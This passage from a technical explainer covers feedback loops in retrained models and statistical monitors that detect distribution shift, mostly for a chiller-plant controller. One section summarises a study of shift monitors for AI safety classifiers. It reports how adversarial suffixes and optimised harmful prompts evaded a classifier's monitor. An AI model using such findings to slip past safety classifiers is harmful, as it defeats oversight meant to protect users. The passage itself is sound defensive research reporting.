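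Lee and Zrnic suggest approaching the optimal model by deploying two slightly different models, for example on two halves of a population, and comparing the results. This would measure the feedback directly, but in a chiller plant it would mean experimenting on live equipment.

### What retraining can recover under strong feedback

Hardt asks what retraining converges to when the model's influence is large. The answer depends on the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. With a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, the update in the example with feedback of 1.2 becomes

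> next prediction = (10 + 1.2 · current prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges for any δ above 0.2. With δ = 0.8, the prediction settles at 16.7 minutes. At that prediction, people watch for 10 + 1.2 × 16.7 = 30 minutes, so the system is stable but predicts little more than half the actual viewing time.

The predictions still rank the videos correctly. For a second video with a baseline of 5 minutes, the prediction settles at 8.3 minutes, still half the prediction for the first. Hardt also shows that a platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. The predictions then converge to the right proportions however strong the positive feedback is. This may be enough to recommend videos, but a limit on water temperature is an absolute number, so a controller that only ranks settings from coldest to warmest could still exceed it.

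Even the ranking is safe only if the feedback is similar for all items. Without a penalty, a video with a baseline of 10 and no feedback settles at 10, while a worse video with a baseline of 6 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 12. In Hardt's analysis of such unequal effects, the result can point in a different direction from the stable signal.

If the feedback is constant, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure it. In the first example the prediction rose by 10 and then by 5, so the feedback is 5/10 = 0.5, and the platform can go straight to the stable point, 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. Drift makes this calculation wrong. If the baseline rises by one minute between the rounds, the second prediction is 16, the estimated feedback is 0.6, and the calculated stable point is 25, but the true stable point has only risen from 20 to 22.

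Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If each new training set is 10% real text and 90% output from the latest model, every round multiplies the difference between the model and the real text by 0.9. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original difference remains. If developers instead keep all old data in a growing pool, with the same 10% of real text in each addition, the difference shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Reducing it to a tenth would then take on the order of ten billion rounds.

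These language-model theorems assume that a model reproduces its training distribution perfectly. Under that assumption, a model trained only on its own output never changes. But research that Hardt cites found that repeated training on generated text can make models lose part of the original distribution. The theorems therefore explain how real text removes an existing error, but they do not bound the new errors that imperfect training adds in each round.

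### When the policy changes the dynamics

A controller differs from a video platform because its actions also determine which states come next. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both the rewards and the dynamics depend on the deployed policy. Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action A with probability p, the rewards are

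> A: 0.5 − ε · p
> B: 0.5 + ε · p

B gets a higher reward than A under any policy that sometimes chooses A, so retraining moves the policy towards always choosing B, which gives an average reward of 0.5. With ε = 0.2, a policy that chooses A a quarter of the time gets 0.45 each time it chooses A and 0.55 each time it chooses B, an average of 0.525. Action A is like a maintenance stop, which reduces output today but makes normal operation more productive. In data from any one deployment, the stops look wasteful. The running robot has the same problem, since retraining on each day's rewards would lead it to keep running until its motors failed.

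*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work in this field for pursuing stable policies that are not optimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

Even reaching a stable policy can be difficult. The convergence theorem of Mandal and colleagues requires the rewards and dynamics to respond smoothly to the policy, and it adds a penalty on the squared visit frequencies. The strength λ of the penalty has to satisfy

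> λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2εᵣ + 5S · εₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ are now the sensitivities of the rewards and dynamics. With 100 states, γ = 0.99, εᵣ = 0 and εₚ = 0.001, λ has to exceed 600 billion. At that strength the rewards would hardly matter, and the policy would mainly spread its visits as evenly as it could.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Mandal and colleagues simulated a grid world in which one agent retrains while others can override its moves. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, retraining stabilized when the other agents responded smoothly to small changes in the policy, but not when they responded abruptly.

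In practice, engineers see the changed world only through the records that the latest policy produces. Each retraining is therefore a new offline learning problem, with the latest policy as the behaviour policy. Mandal and colleagues must assume that this policy's records cover the best policy for the changed environment with a ratio of at most B, and the number of records needed grows with B². *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theory to larger problems and again requires a coverage condition. A policy that always makes the same choice in a given state, like the fixed rules that BCOOLER replaced, meets this condition poorly.

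Most of this theory assumes that the environment responds immediately to a deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the new environment depend on both the previous environment and the deployed policy, which is closer to how machines wear.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy, an assumption that may fail when opponents adapt. The system draws one policy at random from a mixture for each run. Mandal proves that retraining can always find a locally stable mixture, meaning that no small change to its policies would improve the reward. A globally stable mixture, where no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture produces, may not exist.

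A two-step version of Mandal's example shows why. At each step the policy goes left or right. One direction is safe at both steps, and the other ends the run. The environment sets the safe direction to whichever is worse for the deployed policy. Suppose a mixture combines two policies that choose almost at random, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right. Left is safe in one resulting environment and right is safe in the other, and the mixture survives both steps about a quarter of the time.

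Always going left at the first step would not help, because the chance of survival would be a half in one environment and zero in the other, which still averages a quarter. Always going left at both steps would guarantee survival in one environment and failure in the other, for an average of a half. An algorithm that learned from these two environments would therefore switch to always going left. Once deployed, that policy would fail every time, because the environment would make going right the safe choice.

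This problem is limited if no policy can change the dynamics much. Let εₚ now be the largest total change in next-state probabilities, from a fixed reference, that any policy can cause for any state and action. Mandal's algorithm then finds a mixture that other policies can beat by at most about γεₚ/(1 − γ)³ in total discounted reward. With γ = 0.99 and εₚ = 0.001, this bound is 990, but the total reward cannot exceed 100 when each step earns between 0 and 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 with the same γ, engineers would have to show that εₚ is no more than about one in a million.

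## Can a monitor tell that incoming data no longer resemble the training data?

Few engineers could show that their policy changes the dynamics by less than one part in a million. The alternative is to let the policy run with a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when the incoming data stop resembling the log. A good monitor seldom raises an alarm when nothing has changed (a low false-alarm rate) and reports real changes quickly (a short detection delay). The monitors described here use only readings and actions, so they can't detect the dust in the server room.

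### Distance to the nearest record

The simplest monitor scores each new state-action pair by its distance to the nearest pair in the log. Suppose the chiller engineers divide every measurement by its standard deviation, so that 5 °C outdoors, 1 °C of water temperature and 100 kW of cooling demand each count as one unit. The controller chooses 8 °C water when it is 31 °C outdoors and the demand is 700 kW. The nearest record has 8 °C water at 29 °C and 670 kW, so the distance is

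> √(0.4² + 0² + 0.3²) = 0.5

To set an alarm threshold, the engineers can calculate this distance for normal records that they kept out of the log and use the value that only 1% of those distances exceed.

Distance from the training data becomes harder to interpret as the number of measurements grows. With 50 measurements, as in BCOOLER, a harmless difference of 0.3 standard deviations in each adds up to a distance of 2.1, which is more than the 2.0 produced by a single measurement that is two standard deviations off. Because unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a monitor by how well it catches wrong predictions.

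A distance score also misses changes in frequency. Suppose the water was above 10 °C in 5% of the log, and a fouled chiller raises this to 15% in new readings. The log has 500 such records, so every warm reading still has a close neighbour. The number of warm readings rises from about five a day to 14, but the score doesn't detect this because it is calculated for one reading at a time.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

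A statistical test can compare a whole day's readings with the log. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the share of readings below each temperature in the log and in the new day, and measures the largest gap between the two shares. At the usual 5% level, it gives a false alarm on up to 5% of days when nothing has changed, or up to about 18 days a year. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

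Engineers could divide the 5% by 365, which would limit the risk for the whole year to 5%. But then they would have to decide in advance how long the monitor will run. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, add that stricter individual tests also miss more real anomalies.

### Betting that something has changed

A conformal test martingale avoids this problem by treating the monitor as a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It works in four steps:

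1. **Give each reading a strangeness score.** Any fixed rule that produces one number will do. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the water temperature itself would also work.
2. **Turn the score into a p-value by ranking it.** With n reference scores from normal operation, p = (number of reference scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1). If one of 199 reference scores is at least as high, p is 2/200 = 0.01. When nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank, so a p-value of 0.01 or less has a chance of at most 1%.
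3. **Place a fair bet.** The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each reading multiplies it by 0.5/√p. This is fair because the average of 0.5/√p over all p between 0 and 1 is exactly 1.
4. **Keep the running product.** The gambler's wealth after many readings measures the evidence for a change.

| p-value | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

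Two p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the wealth by 25. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the meaning of such a number. If nothing has changed, then

> Pr(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, and let q be the chance of ever reaching it. The average final wealth is at least q/α. In a fair game without debts, no stopping rule can raise the average above the starting wealth of 1, so q is at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, so a wealth of 25 sets off the alarm.

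The 5% applies to the monitor's entire run, however long it lasts. If the operators restart the monitor after an alarm, the new run has its own 5% risk.

The size of the reference sample, n, matters because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With nine reference scores, p can't fall below 0.1, so no single reading can multiply the wealth by more than 1.6.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that if nothing has changed, every ordering of the reference and new scores is equally likely. Independent readings from one fixed distribution meet this condition. Every bet must also stay fair given the earlier p-values. The standard method ensures this by ranking each new score among the reference scores and all earlier new scores, breaking ties at random.

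### Choosing the size of the bet

A monitor can miss a change even if its bet is fair. In the example of the fouled chiller, suppose the monitor uses water temperature as its score. Warm readings have p-values below 0.05, and they now make up 15% of readings. With the bet 0.5/√p, the gambler's wealth typically still shrinks by 3.5% per reading, so the monitor would probably miss the change. With the gentler bet 0.76/p^0.24, which is also fair, the wealth typically reaches 20 after 73 readings, or 18 hours.

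The bet 0.5/√p also loses money while the plant is unchanged, typically shrinking the wealth by 18% per reading. After one day of 96 readings, about a hundred-millionth of the wealth is left, and raising the alarm takes 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row instead of two. After a year without change, it would take about 4,200, or 44 days of such readings. Newer methods therefore learn from earlier p-values how much to bet and in which direction.

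### When changed readings enter the reference sample

The standard method keeps adding readings to the reference sample after a change, which makes later readings look less strange. This would happen, for example, if the sample started with 1,000 normal readings and every reading after the change were higher than all of them.

| Changed readings already in the sample | Typical p-value of the next one | Wealth multiplied by |
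|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

A change this extreme would set off the alarm after two readings if the wealth was still 1. But a subtle change may take hundreds of readings to detect, and by then the changed readings are a large part of the sample.

If the change comes before monitoring starts and the sample contains no older readings, all the readings come from the same changed distribution and there is no change to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that standard conformal martingales failed to detect harmful changes of this kind. They did better when the change came later, but even then only a small fraction of runs detected a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

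### Comparing with a fixed reference sample

The obvious remedy, ranking every new reading against the original sample only, can produce false alarms because a fixed sample never matches normal operation perfectly. If the sample's median is slightly too low by chance, more than half of all normal readings will rank in its upper half. A gambler who learns to bet on high ranks will then keep winning although nothing has changed.

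Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, correct for this by charging a fee that is at least as large as the possible error. In their method, p is the share of reference scores no higher than the new one, so it averages about 0.5 in normal operation. The gambler chooses a bet η between −1 and 1, where a positive η is a bet on high scores. Leaving aside a small smoothing term, each reading multiplies the wealth by

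> 1 + κ · (η · (p − 0.5) − |η| · ε)
> where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The constant κ keeps the result from going negative. With probability 1 − δ, the share of the reference sample below any given value differs from the true share by at most ε. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, ε is 0.039. With η = 1, a reading at p = 0.76 multiplies the wealth by 1.41, while one at p = 0.52 multiplies it by 0.97 because the gain is smaller than the fee.

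If the reference scores and new scores are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for all but a fraction δ of possible reference samples. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the overall chance of a false alarm can be as high as 14.5%.

The fee also hides small changes, because the gambler can make money on average only if the change moves the average p-value by more than ε. If normally distributed scores rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, for example, the average p-value moves by only 0.028, and bringing ε below that takes about 1,900 reference readings. Shaer and colleagues prove that the monitor will eventually raise the alarm for changes above the limit. If the change is there from the start, the expected delay grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is how far the shift in the average p-value exceeds the fee.

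They tested the method on simulated scores and on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. Each photograph's score measured how uncertain an image classifier was about it. With about 500 or more reference photographs, the new method detected the corruptions sooner and more reliably than the standard one.

### A new gambler for every reading

Shaer and colleagues' method can take much longer to detect a change that follows a long quiet period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reports simulations in which normally distributed scores rose by one standard deviation. The method's median delay was 24 readings when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 readings. At one reading every 15 minutes, those delays are six hours and more than two days.

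Their own method divides the initial wealth among an endless series of gamblers, one for each reading. Each gambler keeps their share in cash until their turn comes, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing before it and learns only from changed readings. Each gambler spreads their money over all possible constant bets, so the bets that do well gain weight. The user chooses only α and δ.

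The shares must add up to 1, so later gamblers start with less. The one who starts after 4,000 normal readings gets about 1/400,000 and must multiply it by eight million to set off the alarm alone. If each changed reading allows a 30% gain, this takes 61 readings, compared with 12 for a gambler who starts with the full initial wealth. A gambler who starts after 40,000 normal readings would need 72, so a quiet period ten times as long adds only 11 readings to the delay.

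Liu and colleagues give the same false-alarm guarantee as Shaer and colleagues and also assume independent readings. They prove that the expected delay grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period, and that no monitor can avoid this growth if it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Some older methods instead keep the average time until a false alarm above a set minimum. Their worst-case delay does not depend on the quiet period, but they may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

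In simulations with 4,000 normal readings, the new monitor detected 90% of changes within 72 readings, while the earlier method took 245. On ImageNet-C, after 8,000 clean photographs and with a reference sample of 1,000, the median delay was 51 images for the new monitor and 245 for the earlier method. The theory covers a single lasting change to a new fixed distribution, not gradual or recurring changes, although the monitor did well in simulations of gradual drift. Computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of readings, so ten years of monitoring would take more than a hundred times as much computing time as one year.

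### Predicting the next rank exactly

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also keep the reference sample fixed but need no fee. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. At first, each gap is equally likely to contain the next reading. Once some readings have arrived, gaps that have already caught several are probably wide, and likely to catch more. If nothing has changed, the exact rule is

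> Pr(reading t falls in gap j) = (1 + earlier readings in gap j) / (n + t)

With three reference scores, the first reading has a 1/4 chance of falling in each of the four gaps. If it falls in the top gap, the chance that the second reading does too is 2/5. The gambler makes money only by predicting ranks better than this rule, which already accounts for the possibility that the reference sample is lopsided.

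For independent readings, the chance of ever raising a false alarm, averaged over all possible reference samples, is at most α, with no additional δ. For a particular sample, the chance can be higher than α. Kuang and Xia prove that no monitor can keep this chance at or below α for every sample and every distribution and still detect real changes with probability greater than α.

In nine simulated settings, their method needed 10% to 23% fewer readings than Shaer and colleagues' method to reach an 80% chance of detection. The difference was much larger when the reference sample was small. The table gives the number of corrupted photographs needed to reach the same chance on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images.

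| Reference photographs | Standard martingale | Shaer and colleagues | Kuang and Xia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | more than 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

Kuang and Xia also found that the earlier bets miss changes in spread that leave the average rank the same. For example, when a thermometer becomes noisier, its readings shift equally far up and down. In simulations where the scores' standard deviation rose by half, Shaer and colleagues' method almost never detected the change within 1,000 readings, while a bet on how far each reading lies from the middle of the reference sample detected it in nearly every case. Splitting the initial wealth between the two types of bet covers both types of change with a small loss in performance.

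Some contamination remains, though it is limited, because the rule for the next rank also counts readings taken after a change. If the change is present from the start, the average gain per bet is proportional to (n + 1)/(n + t), where n is the size of the reference sample and t is the number of readings so far. With a reference sample of 1,000, the average gain falls by about half after 1,000 readings.

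Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. An endless stream reveals everything about the new distribution, but nothing more about the old one. For normally distributed scores that have risen by μ standard deviations before monitoring begins, Kuang and Xia prove that any monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit for all distributions satisfies

> Pr(ever detecting the change) ≤ Φ(√n · μ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For μ = 0.1, the limit is 26% with 100 reference readings and 94% with 1,000, however long the monitor runs.

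Neither Kuang and Xia nor Liu and colleagues tested their method against the other's.

| Method | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Growth of the delay with the quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Shaer and colleagues | At most α, except for a share δ of reference samples | Roughly linear in tests |
| Liu and colleagues | The same | Logarithmic |
| Kuang and Xia | At most α, averaged over reference samples | At most roughly the square root, with enough reference data |

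### Monitoring AI safety classifiers

AI companies use safety classifiers to recognise harmful prompts before a language model answers them. Like the chiller policy, a classifier learns from old data and may receive new kinds of input. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested monitors for four classifiers on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones. The main monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure to compare the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a fixed reference.

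The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted 87% of the runs as valid detections and excluded the rest because the monitor had raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 40 prompts, but it varied with the classifier and the type of change. The table gives average delays in prompts.

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Prompts with an adversarial suffix |
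|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard | 70 | 94 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 |

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that an attacker's algorithm has optimised to fool a classifier.

The conditions were favourable, because most altered prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. Leong notes that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. For example, one type of change hid harmful passages in long harmless texts. The software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so two thirds of the prompts that reached the classifiers were entirely harmless, but the monitor still raised alarms.

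A dangerous change can also look normal to a monitor. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that made DeBERTa give them low scores. DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because harmless prompts also get low scores. However, 22 prompts is a small sample for any monitor. Llama Guard gave most of them high scores, and its monitor still detected them in only 14 of 40 runs.

The main monitor's false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. Leong also tried a martingale with 50 gamblers at a time, a new one starting at each prompt. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1%, but Leong describes this as "empirically calibrated on the tested null streams, not as a proven anytime bound". The method reuses a fixed reference sample without a correction like those of Shaer and colleagues or Kuang and Xia. Its argument for limiting false alarms covers only 50 prompts,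 and the test streams were much longer. The streams without a change consisted of scores drawn from the reference sample, so they never included a normal score missing from that sample.

The martingale was also less sensitive. When 20% of prompts came from the altered set, it detected the change in 13% of runs for Llama Guard, while the main monitor detected it in 97%.

Real traffic is more varied than a test stream. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, such as ordinary chats, code and creative writing, the main monitor's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

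### Seasons and correlated readings

All of these guarantees fail for a building whose readings vary with the seasons. Suppose the reference sample covers a whole year evenly, the strangeness score is the outdoor temperature, and the operators start a standard martingale on 1 July. If July's readings all belong to the hottest quarter of the year, every p-value is below 0.25. With the bet 0.5/√p, the wealth typically grows by 65% per reading and passes 20 after six readings. The monitor raises a false alarm within an hour and a half, even though the reference sample includes last July.

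The operators could compare July only with earlier Julys, or summer only with earlier summers. But splitting 1,000 reference readings evenly among four seasons leaves 250 for each, which raises the penalty in Shaer and colleagues' method from 0.039 to 0.077, so the monitor would miss more small changes. Readings within a season would also still differ between afternoon and night.

Correlation between neighbouring readings causes false alarms even without a seasonal pattern. Suppose the outdoor temperature stays the same for two hours, or eight readings, and then jumps to a new independent value. The gambler wins or loses the same bet eight times in a row. Any p-value up to 0.118 then takes the wealth from 1 past 20, since (0.5/√0.118)⁸ ≈ 20. The chance of a false alarm in the first two hours is therefore 12%. If the readings were independent, Ville's inequality would limit the chance of ever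 having a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor ran.

Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time are naturally dependent and so violate exchangeability. In one experiment, Shaer and colleagues used a correlated stream as the change to detect, and their method raised the alarm sooner than the alternatives. The stream had the same average as the reference sample, so the correlation probably triggered the alarm. Readings from a cooling plant are correlated in normal operation too.

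Using only one reading every two hours would remove the dependence in this artificial example, but it would also make every delay eight times as long, so the delays of 24 and 216 readings would become two and 18 days. For highly correlated traffic, Leong suggests taking fewer readings from each session, but adds that this does not by itself establish exchangeability.

For long deployments, Leong also recommends a rolling reference sample, which replaces old readings with recent ones. This adapts to the seasons, but it can hide slow damage such as fouling, because readings from the last 30 days always come from a chiller almost as fouled as it is now. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses weighted martingales that adapt to mild changes in the inputs and are meant to raise the alarm only for harmful ones.

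Engineers can also set the threshold by running the monitor on past data in which nothing went wrong. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses separate runs without a change to find a sharper threshold than 1/α. A plant has few such runs if each must cover all the seasons. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% a year, engineers would need 59 independent normal years without an alarm.

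## How can operators detect that familiar situations now have different outcomes?

To detect this kind of change, a monitor has to record what happened after each decision, as well as the state and the action. In the chiller plant, the next reading arrives after 15 minutes, but a hospital or a bank may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

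Suppose a model fitted to the chiller log predicts the next water temperature from the current readings and the chosen action. Its errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. Then the chillers foul, and the water ends each step 0.2 °C warmer than predicted. No single reading can reveal such a small change, but a running total of the errors can. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

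> new total = max(0, old total + observed temperature − predicted temperature − 0.1)

While the plant is unchanged, the total falls by an average of 0.1 °C per step and keeps returning to zero. After the fouling, it rises by 0.1 °C per step. With an alarm at 4.8 °C, the average delay is about 45 steps, or 11 hours. False alarms occur about once every 60 days if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Operators might never detect the fouling from the temperature alone, because the controller can start the second chiller sooner and keep the water cold.

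Whether a test detects a change in outcomes depends partly on the error measure it uses. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that a test cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of its score the same. For example, if a model used to predict water temperatures 0.3 °C too high and now predicts them 0.3 °C too low, a test based on absolute error will miss the change, even though the water is now warmer than predicted instead of colder.

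Operators who monitor prediction errors can also miss a thermometer with a constant offset, because the changes in its readings stay correct. To detect the dust in the server room, they would have to add a sensor inside the cabinets or wait for failures. A single overheating within 1,000 steps would be strong evidence of a change, since the old risk implied only a 1% chance of that happening.

### Does the training log already contain a change?

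The model of normal behaviour comes from the log, and the world may have changed while the log was being recorded. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for this. Their null hypothesis is that the optimal Q-function, which gives the long-run value of each action in each state under the best policy, stayed the same throughout the log. The test has three steps:

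1. For each candidate date u, estimate the Q-function once from the data before u and once from the data after it.
2. Average the absolute difference between the two estimates over all recorded state-action pairs. Multiply it by √((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀), where T₀ and T are the start and end of the log. This factor is 0.5 in the middle and 0.3 a tenth of the way from either end, where one of the estimates rests on few data. The largest result over all dates is the test statistic.
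3. Simulate 2,000 values of the statistic that reflect estimation error alone. If fewer than 5% of them exceed the real one, reject stationarity.

To find the latest change, the researchers apply the test to the most recent stretch of data and extend that stretch backwards until the test rejects the null hypothesis. They then train a policy only on the data since that point.

In simulations with a change halfway through 100 steps, the test's false rejection rate stayed near the intended 5%, and the estimated times of the change clustered around the true one. Gradual changes were harder to detect. In a simulation modelled on a real health study, the test rejected too often when the stretch being tested began exactly at the change, because the states needed a few steps to settle.

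The real study followed medical interns in the United States for 26 weeks in 2018. Each week, an app had a one-in-four chance of sending an intern messages encouraging physical activity. Interns may get used to such messages or tire of them, so the same message can have a different effect later. Li, Shi and colleagues searched the first 22 weeks of data for changes and used the last four weeks to estimate how many steps a day interns would take under each policy. The table gives the results for a discount factor of 0.9.

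| Specialty | Data kept after the test | Steps, policy from data kept | Steps, policy from all 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | Last 6 weeks | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Paediatrics | Last 5 weeks | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | All 22 weeks | 8,063 | 8,063 |

Two of the three logs appear to mix periods with different conditions. In paediatrics, discarding the old data made the policy slightly worse. The researchers suspect that conditions changed at least twice and that the latest change restored earlier conditions, making the old records useful again. These results are estimates from recorded data, because no interns received messages under the new policies.

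A log that mixes records from before and after a change can invalidate the coverage figures in a safety argument. The chiller log has 50 records of 9 °C water on hot afternoons, which gave a concentrability ratio of 10. If all 50 come from before the change, the log contains no evidence about that choice in the plant as it is now, and the ratio should be infinite.

The test suits logs of human operators because it allows the behaviour policy to change over time, so a new shift with different habits does not count as a change in the world. But it tests for changes in the optimal Q-function rather than in the dynamics. If the reward measures only electricity, a growing risk of freezing may not affect the Q-function, and the test could miss it.

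### Comparing whole runs

In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) look for changed dynamics without estimating values or fitting a model. They treat each run as a string of states and measure the distance between two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one string into the other. If the number of chillers running is 1-1-2-2-1 in one run and 1-2-2-2-1 in another, the distance is 1 because the strings differ by one substitution.

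The main experiment uses a five-by-five maze in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes sideways. The researchers added random noise to these probabilities at four levels, generated 1,000 runs at each level and measured how far the runs departed from the best route. They did this for a policy with fixed choices and one with random choices, which made eight changes to detect. Three of the ten distance and similarity measures detected all eight, and the weakest detected five.

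The average number of edits was 2.65 without noise and 2.75, 2.19, 3.05 and 2.73 as the noise increased. The number of edits therefore doesn't measure how large a change is, and a monitor that flags only increases would miss the change that lowered the average to 2.19.

None of the measures raised a false alarm in ten comparisons where nothing had changed. This is a reason to trust the method's alarms, though ten comparisons rule out only false-alarm rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. Lee and Shim conclude that drift is very probably absent when the method reports none, but that depends on how often the method misses a change, which these comparisons didn't test.

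A second experiment changed the gravity in a pole-balancing task. The researchers trained a new neural network for each gravity setting, whereas a deployed policy would stay the same. Because the policy changed along with the dynamics, the test can't separate the two effects. The number of runs is also a practical problem, since a plant that produces one run a day would need almost three years to produce 1,000.

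### Raising an alarm only when performance gets worse

Many real changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore monitor the risk, meaning the average loss. The loss can be any bounded measure of how bad an outcome is, for example 1 if the plant broke a limit and 0 if it did not. Their rule is

> raise an alarm if L > U + tolerance

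Here U is an upper confidence bound on the risk before deployment, and L is a lower confidence bound on the current risk. The method recalculates L as outcomes arrive, and L stays valid however often it is checked. The user sets the maximum probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Suppose a model made errors in 5% of 1,000 test cases, and U is 7.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm goes off once L passes 12.5%. The model's error rate can therefore double to 10% without setting off the alarm.

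Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method, with a tolerance of ten points, on a network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and moved others sideways. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although people would probably consider it the mildest change. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. An input monitor sensitive enough to detect all these changes would have raised several unnecessary alarms, but it would have raised none in the server room, despite the danger there.

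The monitor's tolerance has to suit the stakes. The dust raised the risk of overheating a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001 per step, but a monitor with a tolerance of five percentage points would not flag the change. The method also allows a relative limit, such as a doubling of the risk. But from a log of 10,000 steps without overheating, operators can conclude only that the old risk was below about 0.0003. The alarm would therefore go off at double that bound, 0.0006, which is 60 times the true old risk.

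If the data keep drifting, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a recent bad one. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 25%. Even with perfect estimates, the average passes 12.5% only after another 600 cases. Operators can instead start a new test at every case, but then the guarantee is only that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ cases on average, where δ is the false-alarm limit of each test. With δ = 5%, that is only 20 cases, so δ has to be far smaller.

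Later methods address the same problem. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected detection delay is shorter for changes that increase the loss more. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor the risk at each moment instead of the long-run average.

### How WATCH separates the causes

Operators cannot tell from a risk alarm whether the inputs or their consequences have changed. WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, runs two conformal martingales side by side. One monitors only the inputs, and the other monitors how far the model's predictions are from the actual outcomes.

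When the input monitor detects a change, WATCH starts to reweight the reference cases. It trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. Suppose 20% of the reference cases come from hot days, but 80% of new cases do. Each hot reference case then gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each mild one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Now a prediction is wrong by 0.5 °C, and the reference errors were larger than that on 20% of hot days and 2% of mild ones:

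> p-value without weights: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%
> p-value with weights: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

WATCH uses weights to compare the new errors with those expected in hot weather, and raises an alarm if the new errors are still too large. Without the weights, a run of hot days would soon look like a failing model.

| Input monitor | Weighted error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
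| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for reweighting |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

Reweighting fails in a severe shift because no weight can make up for missing cases. If the log contains no day above 35 °C, there are no errors from such days to compare with.

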